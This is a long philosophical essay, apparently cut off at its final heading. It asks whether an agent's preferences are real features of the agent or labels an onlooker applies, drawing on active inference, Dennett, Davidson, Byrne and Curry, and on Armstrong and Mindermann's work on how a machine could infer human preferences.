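The onlooker's choice of labels is unusually easy to see in *active inference*, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed to explain how living things perceive and act. The theory has no separate utility function. A preference is a probability distribution over what the agent expects to observe, and the agent acts to make its observations fit that distribution.

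An onlooker can convert the ticket robot's utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 by making each probability proportional to *e* to the power of the utility. The robot then "expects" an apple with probability 0.49, a banana with 0.33 and a cherry with 0.18. When an agent knows what its observations will mean, active inference usually scores an action by how far its likely results are from what the agent expects:

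*Q*(*o*₁) ln(*Q*(*o*₁)/*P*(*o*₁)) + *Q*(*o*₂) ln(*Q*(*o*₂)/*P*(*o*₂)) + ...

Here *P* is the expected distribution, *Q* is the distribution that the action would produce, and lower scores are better. A sure apple scores 0.71, a sure banana 1.11 and a sure cherry 1.71, so the order is right and the gaps match the utilities. But a ticket that gives the three fruits with probabilities of 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18 scores 0, which is better than a sure apple, and the ticket robot never chooses that ticket over a sure apple. If the onlooker multiplies the utilities by 10 before converting them, the apple's probability in *P* rises to 0.98 and the problem nearly goes away. The scores therefore depend on the unit of the utility scale, which von Neumann and Morgenstern left free.

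One can read the 0.49 as a forecast that apples are likely or as a wish for apples, and the formula works the same either way. Researchers in the field mostly accept this and call the number both an expectation and a preference.

Active inference is based on Friston's *free energy principle*, which is meant to apply to anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings. Such a thing spends most of its time in states that are typical of it. A fish, for example, is usually in water. The *surprisal* of a state is −log *p*, where *p* is its probability, so a lasting thing mostly has low surprisal. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2025), in *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics*, show how to describe this as inference. They add a second term to the surprisal, and the sum is the free energy. The second term measures the gap between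 a "belief" that the observer reads into the thing's internal state and the true probabilities of what is outside. It is never negative and is zero when the belief is accurate, so a thing that moves towards lower surprisal also moves towards lower free energy. Attributing the belief to the thing doesn't change its path. They admit that the step looks empty, but say that it allows interesting new interpretations.

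Some critics accuse the theory's supporters of confusing a model with the thing it models. In *Living models or life modelled?*, the philosopher Thomas van Es argues that they confuse the models scientists use to understand organisms with models that organisms themselves use. He objects that if every system that fits the mathematics had a model, models would be everywhere and the word would mean very little. He adds that even when an organism implements the mechanism, its internal states only vary along with things outside it, which doesn't make them representations. His thesis, *Tools for Thought* (2021), combines instrumentalism about the models with realism about this covariation.

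The best-known illustration is the Watt governor, which controls the speed of a steam engine. The engine spins two balls on hinged arms. As it speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. If we ignore friction and the weight of the linkage, the balls hang *g*/ω² below the hinge, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is the speed of rotation. That is about 25 centimetres at 60 revolutions a minute and about 18 at 70.

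Manuel Baltieri, Christopher Buckley and Jelle Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, described the governor's behaviour as active inference. They gave it a model of the engine and derived equations in which it "perceives" the engine's speed and "acts" on the valve to reduce its prediction error. They took this to show that such models are descriptions useful to an observer, and worried that the theory explains little about minds if it can describe nearly any system.

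This is convincing about the model of the engine, which is not physically present in the governor, but less convincing about the preference. An engineer who adjusts the linkage so that the valve closes at a different height changes the speed towards which the governor pushes the engine, regardless of how anyone describes it. One could say that the governor has a set speed and no model, and leave open whether a set speed counts as a preference. Van Es's realism about covariation seems to permit this. However, the governor would fail the test that Kenton and colleagues proposed for agents, because if someone reversed the valve, the governor would drive the engine faster and faster.

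Friston has since defended the phrase "as if", which appears throughout the literature on the principle, in *The Physics of 'As If'*. The paper replies to a 2025 book by the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff, who argues that scientists can describe the brain as making inferences only by idealising it. For Friston, "as if" marks a mathematical equivalence that people can interpret in several ways. He compares it to treating the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity. Someone landing there has to know about the craters, but an astronomer following its orbit can ignore them, and Friston says the simple description is then exact. He claims the same for inference as a description of large groups of neurons.

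The comparison is slightly overstated, since the moon's uneven shape has small effects on its orbit. A more serious difficulty is that more than one description of the same thing can be exact. Everyone who tracks the moon gets the same position, apart from the choice of coordinates. But two people who track a governor can agree about every movement while one says that it prefers 60 revolutions a minute and the other says that it expects 60.

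Friston's side now concedes much of this. *A tale of two densities* (Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston, 2019) had already argued that the models in active inference serve to control action and are not inner maps of the world. The 2025 paper goes further and calls inference a "useful explanatory fiction" that the object may or may not entertain. It says that onlookers can in principle tell any story about a system's internal states that the observable evidence supports, because those states are hidden by definition. That is true of an onlooker who has only black-box knowledge, but a mechanic can open the governor and will find that some of the stories are false.

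### Taking language models at their word

Some *interpretationists*, philosophers who follow Dennett and Davidson, have applied their view to language models. *AI Wellbeing* considers language agents, which are programs that use a language model to decide what to do and keep a written record of what has happened to them. Language agents in one simulated town organised a Valentine's Day party. The paper holds that their behaviour would be very hard to explain without mentioning the party as a goal, which is enough for an interpretationist to say that they desired it. A follower of Fodor would look for a stored representation of the desire, and *AI Wellbeing* suggests that the best candidate is a sentence in the agent's record of the form "You desire that...".

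Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider models that make up a new name and use it to refer to a new thing. This is easier to explain if the models have intentions than if they only pass on what people have written. An interpretationist can say that the models have intentions without finding anything inside them that corresponds to an intention. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use a stricter standard that considers both a model's internal representations and whether it has stable dispositions to act. The evidence for such dispositions is less clear.

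Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that attempts to match a model's internal features with beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that researchers should start from behaviour. But a model's behaviour can be fragile too, as when its answers to a survey change with the format of the questions, so the difficulties with probes and steering in the last section may not favour interpretationism. Dennett's dots suggest how an interpretationist should handle fragile behaviour. If one set of preferences predicts most of what a model does under many wordings, the exceptions are noise around a real pattern. If every new wording needs its own set, the list of corrections soon becomes as long as the list of answers, and there is no pattern for "prefers" to describe.

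## Does the onlooker's own model raise the labelling problem again?

An onlooker who attributes a preference to a robot is also running an algorithm, and one can ask what makes some state of that algorithm mean "preference". Armstrong raised this problem in the comments on *Learning human preferences* when he asked whether a derivation that only onlookers run isn't just a labelled model in their heads. His argument seems to be:

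1. An onlooker applies *f* to the agent's parameters and gets a ranking.
2. The onlooker takes the ranking to be the agent's preferences, which amounts to giving it the label "preferences".
3. A model with a part labelled "preferences" is a labelled model.
4. So the onlooker has a labelled model, even if the agent contains nothing that deserves the label.

The commenter could accept all of this, having already said that the onlookers run *f*. To get an objection, one has to add some steps that Armstrong didn't write down:

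5. The onlooker's label is a state of the onlooker's own algorithm.
6. An algorithm doesn't determine what its states stand for.
7. So the onlooker's label needs a label from somebody else, whose label needs another, and so on.

This is a *regress of labels*. It concerns how any state comes to be about anything, not just preferences, because an onlooker who thinks that the robot prefers apples has a belief about the robot rather than a preference for apples. Philosophers call this property intentionality. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) explain it as aboutness, which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks.

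There is also a *regress of standards*. One onlooker counts the table robot's wins and another counts its losses. To choose between these derivations, they need a standard, such as brevity or success in prediction. But there are rival standards, so they need a reason for choosing one, and someone can ask for a reason for that reason.

Each regress could arise without the other. The two onlookers would need a reason to count wins even if every word had a fixed meaning. And if counting wins were the only derivation anyone could think of, one could still ask what makes the result mean "most preferred".

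### A machine that reads the robot

Suppose an engineer builds a *list machine*. It reads the table robot's three entries through a cable, counts how often each fruit wins, and prints the fruits in order, with the most wins at the top. For the original table, it prints apple, banana, cherry.

The apple's place at the top of the list doesn't make it the robot's favourite, since many lists put the worst thing first. A printed heading, "Most preferred first", wouldn't help, because the machine would print whatever heading the engineer typed. The code doesn't settle which end of the list is the favourite, because an engineer who thought that the robot always takes what it dislikes could write the same program and read the top line as the robot's least favourite fruit.

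Perhaps the list gets its meaning from what happens next. Suppose a trolley reads the list and brings the robot a fruit.

| What the top line stands for | What the trolley is for | What it brings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most preferred | Pleasing the robot | Apple |
| Most preferred | Annoying the robot | Cherry |
| Least preferred | Pleasing the robot | Cherry |
| Least preferred | Annoying the robot | Apple |

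If the trolley brings apples, the first and last rows both fit, so the reversed twin problem also arises in the equipment that reads the robot.

As long as the table is orderly, though, the top line of the list shows which fruit the robot takes most often, much as a tree's rings show its age. This is true even if nobody reads or interprets the list. But an onlooker still needs a reason to conclude that the fruit the robot takes most often is the one it most prefers.

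The engineer also has to decide what the machine should do with a cycle, in which each fruit wins once. If it breaks ties alphabetically, it prints apple, banana, cherry for both cyclic tables. Three of the eight possible tables then produce that list, although two of those three contain no ranking. The engineer could make the machine print "no ranking" instead, but would need a reason for either decision, so the regress of standards can begin with ordinary programming choices.

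### Does every model have this problem?

The regress of labels affects every model, including one in which the counter has four legs, so it can't show that preferences belong to the onlooker. The comparison with legs answers the regress of standards less completely. People can disagree about whether a central pillar is a leg, but once they agree, they can look at the counter to see how many legs it has. Two people can agree that an agent's preferences are whatever it is trying to satisfy and still disagree about what the table robot prefers, because its choices fit both rankings.

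In an older LessWrong discussion, one commenter tried to treat preferences as a special case, arguing that brains project them onto a world that contains only behaviour. Another asked whether human knowledge then also existed only in our models of the world. The first replied that knowledge can in principle take a mechanical form, without a person in the system. He also held that a written copy of Newton's law of gravitation isn't in itself about the planets, because only a reader connects the two, just as a round rock that looks like the moon isn't about the moon.

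But a reader's head contains physical patterns too. The commenter accepted this and said that aboutness is never in the thing itself, whether a thermostat or a person. This makes his position more consistent but harder to state, because his claim that brains project preferences is supposed to be about brains. If he can make claims about brains without any special link between his words and brains, someone else can make claims about preferences in the same way.

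### Functions without onlookers

Another reply is that *f* is a mathematical function, and a function doesn't need anyone to compute it, just as the diners' average bill was £20 before anyone worked it out. Alex Byrne's *Interpretivism* (1998) makes a related point about theories of belief. If a theory supplies fixed rules for deriving a person's beliefs from facts about that person, an interpreter who applies the rules adds nothing, so the theory doesn't need one. Byrne finds this attitude in Lewis, whose question about what Karl believes and wants was "how do the facts determine these facts?" rather than how anyone could work them out.

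This answers the regress of labels as far as the ranking is concerned. No onlooker has to be in any state for *f*(a, b, c) to have a value, so no state needs a label.

With eight possible tables and six ways to rank three fruits, 6⁸ = 1,679,616 functions assign a ranking to each table. One of them returns cherry, apple, banana whatever the table contains. They all exist in the same sense as the function that counts wins, so that function's existence doesn't stop the regress of standards.

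The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a standard that would exclude at least some uses of the word "wants". In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he asks why anyone should explain movements by thoughts and wants when chemical explanations are more general and could be more precise. One possible answer is that we often don't know the chemistry, but Bennett prefers what he calls the *unity condition*. Roughly, we may explain behaviour by what an animal or person wants if that accounts for a group of movements that have no single mechanical explanation. A woman who searches a cupboard, walks to a shop and phones a neighbour uses different muscles each time, but "she wants tea" explains all three.

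The table robot fails this test because one mechanism, the look-up, explains everything it does. That seems sensible. But "she wants to avoid tea and is hopeless at it" also unites the woman's movements, so an onlooker can use the condition to decide when to speak of wants, but it doesn't fully determine which wants to attribute.

### What use can settle

An encyclopedia is about Napoleon because people who know about Napoleon use its sentences to tell each other things. Dennett and Haugeland imagine putting the encyclopedia into a computer that answers typed questions. On the usual view, the computer is still a tool, though a naive user might mistake it for a person, and its answers mean something only because of how people use it. The list machine seems to be the same kind of tool. Its users can even determine what counts as a mistake, as the owners of Dennett's vending machine do when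 they use it in Panama, where accepting an American quarter is an error.

But if a label means what its users intend, we can ask what gives their intentions their meaning. Byrne describes a similar regress. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body with no brain, which a computer on Mars controls using an enormous list of what a typical person would do in each situation. This is a much larger version of the table robot. If an interpreter had to know whether the Martian puppeteers could think before deciding whether the body could, she might never finish, because the Martians might be puppets of Venusians, who might be puppets of Plutonians.

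Byrne's solution is to leave out the puppeteers. He thinks that shrinking the computer and putting it inside the skull should not change our opinion of the body's mental life. We can likewise ask what the list does instead of who is behind it.

Dennett made a related suggestion about theories that explain thinking by putting little people in the head. Such a theory explains nothing if each little person needs all the abilities of the whole person. But if the little people at each level are simpler than those above, the lowest can be simple enough for a machine to do their job. The trolley, for instance, only has to match the word on the top line to the word on a bin, which it can do without a reader inside it.

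So use can stop the regress of labels, but the trolley's behaviour still fits two pairs of labels and aims. Adding more machines won't help if someone can reverse all their labels and aims together. To rule out the reversed reading, the onlooker has to assume that whoever built the machines was reasonably good at getting what they wanted. Hardly anyone would question that assumption about engineers, but the onlooker needed the same kind of assumption for the robot.

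Another possible standard for the best *f* is how well it serves the onlooker's purposes. This creates a difficulty that doesn't arise for legs, because a purpose is itself something the onlooker wants. If what an agent wants always depends on a derivation that someone chose for a purpose, then what the onlooker wants depends on another derivation, and on somebody else's purpose.

The difficulty may not be fatal, since people usually begin with purposes that they don't question. A commenter on *Grokking the intentional stance* makes a similar point about knowledge in general. People have accumulated a lot of knowledge, despite the argument that every justification needs another, without end, and that nobody therefore really knows anything. The commenter complains that opponents call this response "pragmatism" as if that refuted it.

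Nobody has an ultimate standard for physics, which is a good reason not to demand one for preferences. But an engineer who uses bad physics may find out when the bridge falls down. A helper who wrongly brings the table robot cherries can't discover the mistake from the robot's choices, because they fit the reversed ranking too.

### Two people and a table

Davidson described how people can fix meanings together, so that no interpreter has to come first. Suppose a child says "table" while looking at a table. The word has many causes, including the light, the image in the child's eye and events in the child's nerves. According to Davidson, the word is about the table rather than those other causes because an adult who hears the child is also responding to the table. He called this *triangulation* because lines drawn from the two people to the causes of their responses would cross at the table.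 He held that without a second creature, the question of what the child's thoughts are about has no answer, not even an unknown one.

If he was right, the regress of labels stops with the child and the adult. Each one's responses help give meaning to the other's words, so they don't need a third person to label them both.

Byrne objects that this argument implausibly implies that if nobody had ever overheard him say "chair", there would be no answer to what he meant by it. A defender of Davidson could reply that an interpreter *would* have understood Byrne if one had been there. But then a possible interpreter is enough, and the argument that an actual one is necessary fails. This is a serious objection to Davidson's claim, although it leaves open the weaker claim that other people help to make the meanings of our words more definite.

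Triangulation also works better for "table" than for "preferred". When two people watch the robot take an apple, the shared cause of their responses is the taking of the apple. If one means "likes most" by "preferred" and the other means "likes least", they will still say the word at the same moments. They may discover the difference when both try to please the robot and one brings apples while the other brings cherries. But they can discover it this way only if each can tell that the other is trying to please the robot, which requires already having interpreted the other's aims.

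Interpreters also need a standard for what to attribute to each other, and Byrne mentions two that the philosopher Simon Blackburn distinguishes. An interpreter who follows the *principle of charity* tries to attribute true beliefs to the other person, while one who follows the *principle of humanity* tries to attribute intelligible ones. The two principles can lead interpreters to attribute different preferences. Suppose a shopkeeper has polished a real apple until it looks like wax, and a woman takes the banana beside it. An interpreter following the principle of charity would conclude that she believes the apple is real and so prefers bananas. One following the principle of humanity would conclude that she probably mistook the apple for wax, as anyone would, and that her choice reveals little about whether she likes apples.

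The principle of humanity gives the better answer here. Most people would agree because they know how easily they could make the same mistake. That is a reason to choose this standard, but it wouldn't persuade a creature that never made such mistakes.

Some philosophers end the regress of standards by accepting that several answers may be equally good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* takes the work of W. V. O. Quine and Davidson to show that there can never be a single correct way to determine what someone means and believes. Byrne notes that an ideal interpreter should then report that the matter is indeterminate, and say the same of an exact physical duplicate. The list machine could likewise print both rankings, but something would still have to determine what the trolley brings the robot.

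### Content that needs no interpreter

On Searle's view, the regress of labels ends with people. When the engineer thinks "apples are its favourite", the thought has its meaning without anyone interpreting it, and the list gets its meaning from such thoughts.

Dennett and Haugeland reply that the usual contrast between people and tools is persuasive but isn't really an argument. They return to the vending machine and give it a simple memory, a counter of accepted coins, which reads 1,435,792 when the machine arrives in Panama. They ask whether accepting its first Panamanian coin is then a correct detection or a mistake from force of habit. The memory doesn't seem to settle this. Searle could agree, since he never thought adding memory to a machine would give it intrinsic content. The example is more of a problem for someone who thinks people differ from vending machines only in how much they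 store.

Intrinsic content in the onlooker would guarantee that the engineer's thought really is about what the robot prefers. But the thought might still be false, and one could still ask which *f* would make it true, so the regress of standards wouldn't stop there. Intrinsic desires in the *agent* would stop it, because the right derivation would be whichever one returned those desires, but this would work only for agents that have them. Searle would say that the table robot wants fruit only in the way that a lawn is thirsty, so he can treat counting wins and counting losses as two figures of speech.

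### Taking a stance

Dennett's critics raised a version of the regress of labels long before 2020. Someone who takes the intentional stance towards a robot supposes that it wants something, and this supposition is itself a state with content.

This problem is most awkward for a thorough instrumentalist. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, discuss Dennett's sketch of an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, although people can't in practice avoid talking about them. If so, strictly speaking nobody has ever believed that a robot wanted anything. Lynne Rudder Baker (1989), in *Instrumental Intentionality*, argued that Dennett couldn't combine instrumentalism about attitudes with thorough physicalism, because his official theory conflicts with how he treats its key concepts. The conflict is easy to see in the idea of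 a stance, since people choose stances and have reasons for choosing them.

In 1996 the philosopher Marc Slors made a narrower objection, that Dennett couldn't explain what taking the intentional stance is. Dennett held that one can discern beliefs and desires only from that stance. He therefore can't define it as attributing beliefs and desires, because he wants the stance to explain those concepts. Calling it a way of predicting behaviour isn't enough either, because physics is also a way of predicting behaviour.

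Slors later proposed describing what people do when they take the intentional stance in other terms, including the social rules they follow and when they use words such as "belief". He combined this with an idea from Daniel Hutto and Glenda Satne. A frog that flicks its tongue at a fly is directed at the fly because natural selection made it respond that way, whether or not anyone attributes a purpose to it. Human beliefs and desires arise when people train each other to respond to a much wider range of things, including words. On this account, attributing a desire still requires an onlooker, but the regress ends in responses that nobody had to attribute. The account also implies that only humans can take the intentional stance, whereas Dennett thought other animals could.

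Dennett can also reply that if a pattern in behaviour is real whether or not anyone notices it, then taking a stance can be one more pattern in an onlooker's behaviour, with no need for a further onlooker to make it real. This seems to stop the regress of labels. But it relies on the realist part of his view, so someone who thinks preferences exist only in descriptions can't use it.

Byrne defines *interpretivism* as the view that we can know, without investigation, that a person believes something if and only if an ideal, suitably informed interpreter would attribute that belief to them. The definition mentions the interpreter's judgements, which are also beliefs, but Byrne doesn't accuse Dennett of arguing in a vicious circle. Interpretivism could still be true. Someone might similarly hold that a state of affairs is good if and only if an ideal impartial observer would judge it good. Byrne's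 criticism is that interpretivism doesn't tell us what having a belief *consists in*, because it presupposes that the interpreter has beliefs.

Byrne rejects interpretivism mainly because he thinks people can have beliefs that no interpreter would discover. Suppose you are walking alone in a forest and notice a rabbit, but give no sign of having seen it and soon forget it. You did believe there was a rabbit there, because you would have told a hunter if you had met one a moment later. Byrne also imagines someone with extraordinary senses who believes, on excellent evidence, that nobody is observing him. If an interpreter came to observe him, he would notice her and stop believing this.

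The forest case works against an interpreter who sees only what people actually do, and it gives a realist some support by showing that a state of mind can exist when nobody is in a position to detect it. But it doesn't solve the labelling problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann's onlooker already knows what you would have said to the hunter, and to anyone else you might have met, and still can't tell what you want without assuming something about your rationality.

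In *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, a recent defence of interpretivism, Devin Sanchez Curry argues that having an attitude depends on fitting an interpreter's model, not on anyone's verdict. In Curry's example, George pretends to be an ethical vegetarian to impress his new boss, Nadia. According to Nadia's model, a person who thinks it wrong to eat meat refuses burgers even when alone and is sincere in criticising factory farms. George doesn't fit this model, so he doesn't have the belief, although Nadia judges that he does.

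The list machine can be wrong in the same way. If dirt on its sensor makes it read the banana-and-cherry entry as a win for cherry, it prints the order apple, cherry, banana, which is a mistake by its own rule of counting wins.

Curry requires an actual interpreter with an actual model, so one can ask how the first interpreters got their models. Some philosophers object that people must have had beliefs before they could interpret anyone. Curry replies that early humans may have had only dispositions to act, think and feel, and that some patterns of these became beliefs once people began to interpret one another. When we picture those early humans as believers, we are applying our own models to them. His reply is a coherent way to stop the regress of labels, provided that a model can begin as a pattern of dispositions.

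Curry's theory doesn't determine which model is right, however. Curry accepts that the details of the model vary between cultures and perhaps between individuals, so George could have a belief relative to one person's model and lack it relative to another's. Likewise, the table robot prefers apples relative to a model that counts wins and cherries relative to one that counts losses.

### The agent as its own onlooker

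People also interpret themselves, and their own view of what they want may seem decisive. A woman who wants tea doesn't usually discover this by counting her past orders. Smith (2006), in *Davidson, Interpretation and First-Person Constraints on Meaning*, discusses the complaint that Davidson views minds too much from the outside and neglects the first person.

A commenter on Armstrong's post about alien theories of mind made a similar objection. He said that he knew his own preferences, so a perfect simulation of his brain must contain that information. He argued that a complete specification of the algorithm would also specify how it felt from the inside. The claim that nobody could infer his preferences from his brain seemed to him to contradict the fact that he was doing so at that moment.

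Armstrong pointed him to the theorem he had proved with Mindermann, and said a machine would need someone to define the human theory of mind for it or to show it where in the brain to look. Access to the brain would make the task easier, since a scientist could point to a pleasure centre or a region involved in memory, but the machine would still need some labels.

The commenter then granted that his proposal might only replace the problem with a similar one, because finding his values in the simulation would require specifying which part of the algorithm "feels like" it has values. He had also been thinking only of humans, whereas the proof was about all possible minds, and he now expected a method for picking out human values to do worse on other kinds of mind.

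He may have conceded slightly too much. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about policies, so it doesn't show that his complete brain leaves his preferences undetermined. He lacked a way for someone else to find them there, but he could still have been right about having them. His confidence that he knew them isn't proof, though, since Joe is just as confident in front of the mirror as he is in the cafeteria.

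An agent might also have views about how to settle such conflicts. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* summarises Armstrong's agenda, which starts from *partial preferences*, simple comparisons a person makes within their own model of a situation. The onlooker sorts these into levels, with preferences about preferences higher up, and combines them from the top down, revising the procedure after each level. If Joe wants his calmer judgements to outweigh his cravings, that wish can affect how the onlooker treats his choice of cake.

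This answer to the regress of standards is attractive because much of the standard comes from the agent. But the onlooker needs some procedure for reading the top level before Joe's views can revise it. And Joe may endorse his calmer judgements only when he is calm.

Self-interpretation can help a robot, but only up to a point. Suppose the engineer installs the list machine inside a table robot whose entries form a cycle: apple beats banana, banana beats cherry, and cherry beats apple. The robot reads its own table, finds the cycle and, following a new instruction, changes one entry to remove it. Changing any of the three entries would work. Changing the apple-and-cherry entry gives the ranking apple, banana, cherry; changing the apple-and-banana entry gives banana, cherry, apple; and changing the banana-and-cherry entry gives cherry, apple, banana.

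The robot had no ranking for an onlooker to find until the change, and its own interpretation of itself helped produce the ranking it has now. But each possible repair puts a different fruit first, and the cycle gives no reason to choose one repair over another, so the robot needs a rule for choosing which entry to change. The engineer has to supply that rule, or another rule the robot can use to choose it.

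## What follows for a machine that must learn a person's preferences?

Suppose an engineer builds a machine to do a woman's shopping, and it can watch her for years and even scan her brain. If her preferences are a labelled part of her algorithm, the machine might look in the wrong place or misread them, but better instruments would help. If her preferences come from a derivation *f* that only onlookers run, somebody has to specify *f* before the machine can start. Two machines with the same complete record of her but different versions of *f* could then buy her different food, and more observation would not resolve the disagreement.

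This was the practical problem behind the 2020 exchange. Since behaviour and simplicity don't determine what a person wants, Armstrong concluded that people must tell the machine something about what preferences are like. He and Mindermann had earlier called assumptions about a person's values or biases *normative assumptions*. By 2020 he used the wider term *structural assumptions*, which also covers beliefs and other parts of an agent's internal structure.

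### Which labels do the assumptions rule out?

The *camera robot* has the score robot's three scores and a memory of which fruits are on the counter. The memory changes with every offer. The robot lowers a fruit's score very slightly whenever a fruit of that kind turns out to be rotten, and it takes the fruit on the counter with the highest score. An onlooker has the robot's code but no labels.

Armstrong starts with an almost trivial assumption that observations change beliefs and preferences, and that both feed the action selector. This rules out the label "Tuna" and any labelling in which the arrows run the wrong way. The onlooker can still swap "beliefs" with "preferences", or shrink either box to a wire, so Armstrong adds that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs.

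| What the onlooker labels "preferences" | Fits the arrows? | Changes more slowly than "beliefs"? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The three scores | Yes | Yes |
| The memory of the counter, with the scores as "beliefs" | Yes | No |
| A wire from the camera, with another wire as "beliefs" | Yes | No |
| Nearly the whole robot, with a wire as "beliefs" | Yes | No, if any change counts |
| The three scores, read as dislikes | Yes | Yes |

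The result in the fourth row depends on how the onlooker measures change, because most of the robot's code stays the same from one offer to the next. The reversed reading in the last row passes both tests, since a dislike can be as steady as a liking.

Assuming that beliefs change faster than preferences can also lead an observer to mistake one for the other. The camera robot's scores might be slowly learned estimates of how often each fruit is rotten, which would make them beliefs. Similarly, a person may change their taste in music several times without ever doubting that winter is colder than summer.

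For people, Armstrong suggests more specific assumptions. One is that a red face and shouting are signs of anger. This helps rule out the reversed reading, in which a man who shouts at a waiter is pleased with his soup. Another is that sudden changes in preference come with large personal crises. Joe has no crisis between the mirror and the cafeteria, so under this assumption the machine could not explain his behaviour by a change in preferences. A third kind identifies some behaviour as a bias. If a buyer offers more for a bottle of wine after writing down a high number, the machine cannot conclude that high numbers make wine more valuable to him.

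Armstrong hopes to add such assumptions until only something that is clearly a preference can fit them all. But people have to add them explicitly, because observation can at most give the machine an unlabelled white box, a model of the person's internal workings that doesn't identify which parts are preferences.

### How many assumptions would be enough?

Armstrong left open whether a few such assumptions would be enough (his optimistic scenario) or whether beliefs, biases and preferences are too entangled for that (his pessimistic one). He also claimed, informally, that preferences, the human theory of mind and the other elements are equally hard to learn, so a program that could easily deduce one could easily deduce the rest.

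He illustrated the danger with an alien who studies humans. Members of her species are sincere when they speak in public and with strong emotion, so she assumes that humans are too. A lot of evidence fits her assumption. For example, humans praise powerful people in public and mock them in private, but they also behave servilely towards them, so she takes the praise to be sincere.

She gives no weight to calm private statements, so if someone takes her aside and calmly explains her mistake, she ignores the explanation and may even agree politely. If people then stage an emotional public correction, she may notice that they planned it calmly beforehand and dismiss it as insincere. She would be right that it was staged, and noticing this would strengthen her belief in a false theory.

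One commenter was surprised by her confidence and expected an alien in her position to be very unsure. Armstrong replied that she might predict people better than they predict themselves, and then her predictions would give her no reason for doubt. Another commenter argued that any machine needs labelled examples of good and bad outcomes anyway, and that it could use these to learn which statements to trust.

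That second objection is reasonable, but labelled examples are one way to supply the assumptions Armstrong says are necessary. The commenter mainly disagrees with him about how hard it is to supply enough of those assumptions. The alien story is invented, so it doesn't settle this, but it shows how a wrong theory of mind could survive a lot of evidence, including people's attempts to correct it.

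### Learning how people read one another

Armstrong is optimistic mainly because people already make the necessary assumptions about each other. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he describes Alice playing poker against Bob. If she calls his bet, she may want money and expect to win, or she may want Bob and expect to lose to him. An observer could watch how she responds when he flirts, or what she does after glimpsing his cards, but would have to assume something about how people in love behave to draw a conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows for an Alice who wants Bob and yet acts, in every possible situation, exactly like an Alice who wants money, though she wouldn't seem human to us.

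People make similar assumptions about each other, so they often agree that a person is angry or that drink impairs their judgement. Armstrong proposed that a machine should extract these shared assumptions and use them to work out what a person wants. He described the problem as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

A critic in the comments asked why it would be easier to learn the standards people use to infer each other's values than to learn the values themselves. Armstrong answered that the standards would work for everyone, whereas learning one person's values doesn't give you anyone else's. He also made the stronger claim that the standards "form part of a definition of human values". In his view, the ways people model each other's values exist in the world for a machine to learn directly, but human values don't.

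On this proposal, *f* is a shared practice that belongs neither to the agent alone nor to any one onlooker. An onlooker can be wrong about Alice, just as someone can mistake a screwdriver for a spoon. The proposal seems hasty to me if it means that everyone's present reading must be right.

Alice's friends might all think she wants money, but with more time and information they might conclude that she wants Bob. The critic didn't want a machine to act on the friends' first judgement. Armstrong asked what it would mean for her to "actually" have the other values, and the critic could offer only a rough definition, based on what an onlooker would conclude after long reflection.

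The critic also objected that the standards are themselves in people's heads, so a machine that tries to infer them faces the same problem. One commenter suggested that people understand others by simulating them, and so need to assume little more than that others are human too. A machine with a very different mind can't understand people this way.

Armstrong accepted that extracting the standards is no easier than extracting preferences, but he didn't think either was impossible. He proposed to look inside the person for what he called *proto-preferences*, which are mental models of situations together with the person's judgments that some outcomes in them are better or worse than others. The theorem about policies doesn't rule out finding proto-preferences, because two people with the same policy could have different models. The machine still needs the normative assumption that these judgments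 correspond to what the person wants.

The critic was more optimistic about this than about any other approach to learning values, but saw a further difficulty. If Alice imagines what Bob wants, her brain contains a model of Bob that includes his likes and dislikes, and the machine has to know that these aren't hers. The critic also doubted that neuroscientists could find such models within ten years. Armstrong admitted that his appeal to neuroscience was close to science fiction for now.

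### From parts to a whole

Armstrong's 2019 research agenda combines these parts into a single utility function. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) explains that the agenda leaves most of the inference to the machine, while people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method of combination. For example, suppose a man wants to date someone because he thinks it would make him happy and respected. The machine would count happiness and respect among his preferences, and would steer him away from the date if he was wrong about its effects.

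So the agent supplies the parts, and the method's designer supplies much of *f*. One commenter concluded that the finished utility function exists only in the AI's model of the person, and that there are no "actual preferences" for the AI to check it against. Armstrong preferred to say that people have no *consistent* preferences, and that the machine looks for a good approximation to the inconsistent ones. On his wording, the machine can still be right or wrong about something in the person. But when two of the man's preferences conflict, the method still has to determine which approximation is good.

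Charlie Steiner sympathises with the agenda but thinks it specifies too many parts by hand. In *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, he compares it to early image recognition, where researchers designed features for programs to look for, until much larger models with almost no hand-designed features did better. He also suspects that most of the difficulty is hidden in the first step. A machine may already need an "artificial intentional stance", a family of strategies for understanding people, to extract a simple preference along with the mental model behind it.

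Steiner didn't think a large model would acquire this stance just by learning to predict. Values appear in descriptions more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics, and he expected a machine trained only for prediction to move towards lower-level descriptions as it gained resources. Adding a text channel, so that it also learned human words, would not prevent this in the long run.

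Another commenter replied that people's brains also encode the world differently, yet a traveller can learn what foreigners value. Steiner answered with the example of someone who wants to stay healthy. Today, a description of healthy organs would serve about as well as the word "healthy". If technology allowed people to replace their organs with machines, the two descriptions would recommend different things, and nothing in the earlier data would show which one the person meant.

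The commenter proposed that the machine find cases where its reasonable guesses differ and ask the person about those. This would help with many ordinary purchases, but Steiner doubted that it would be enough for unfamiliar and important choices, where people contradict themselves or say things to protect their self-image. His claim about prediction concerns machines with vast resources, and he offered no experiment to support it, so a machine with far fewer resources might still learn human concepts from text.

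### When the model of choice is wrong

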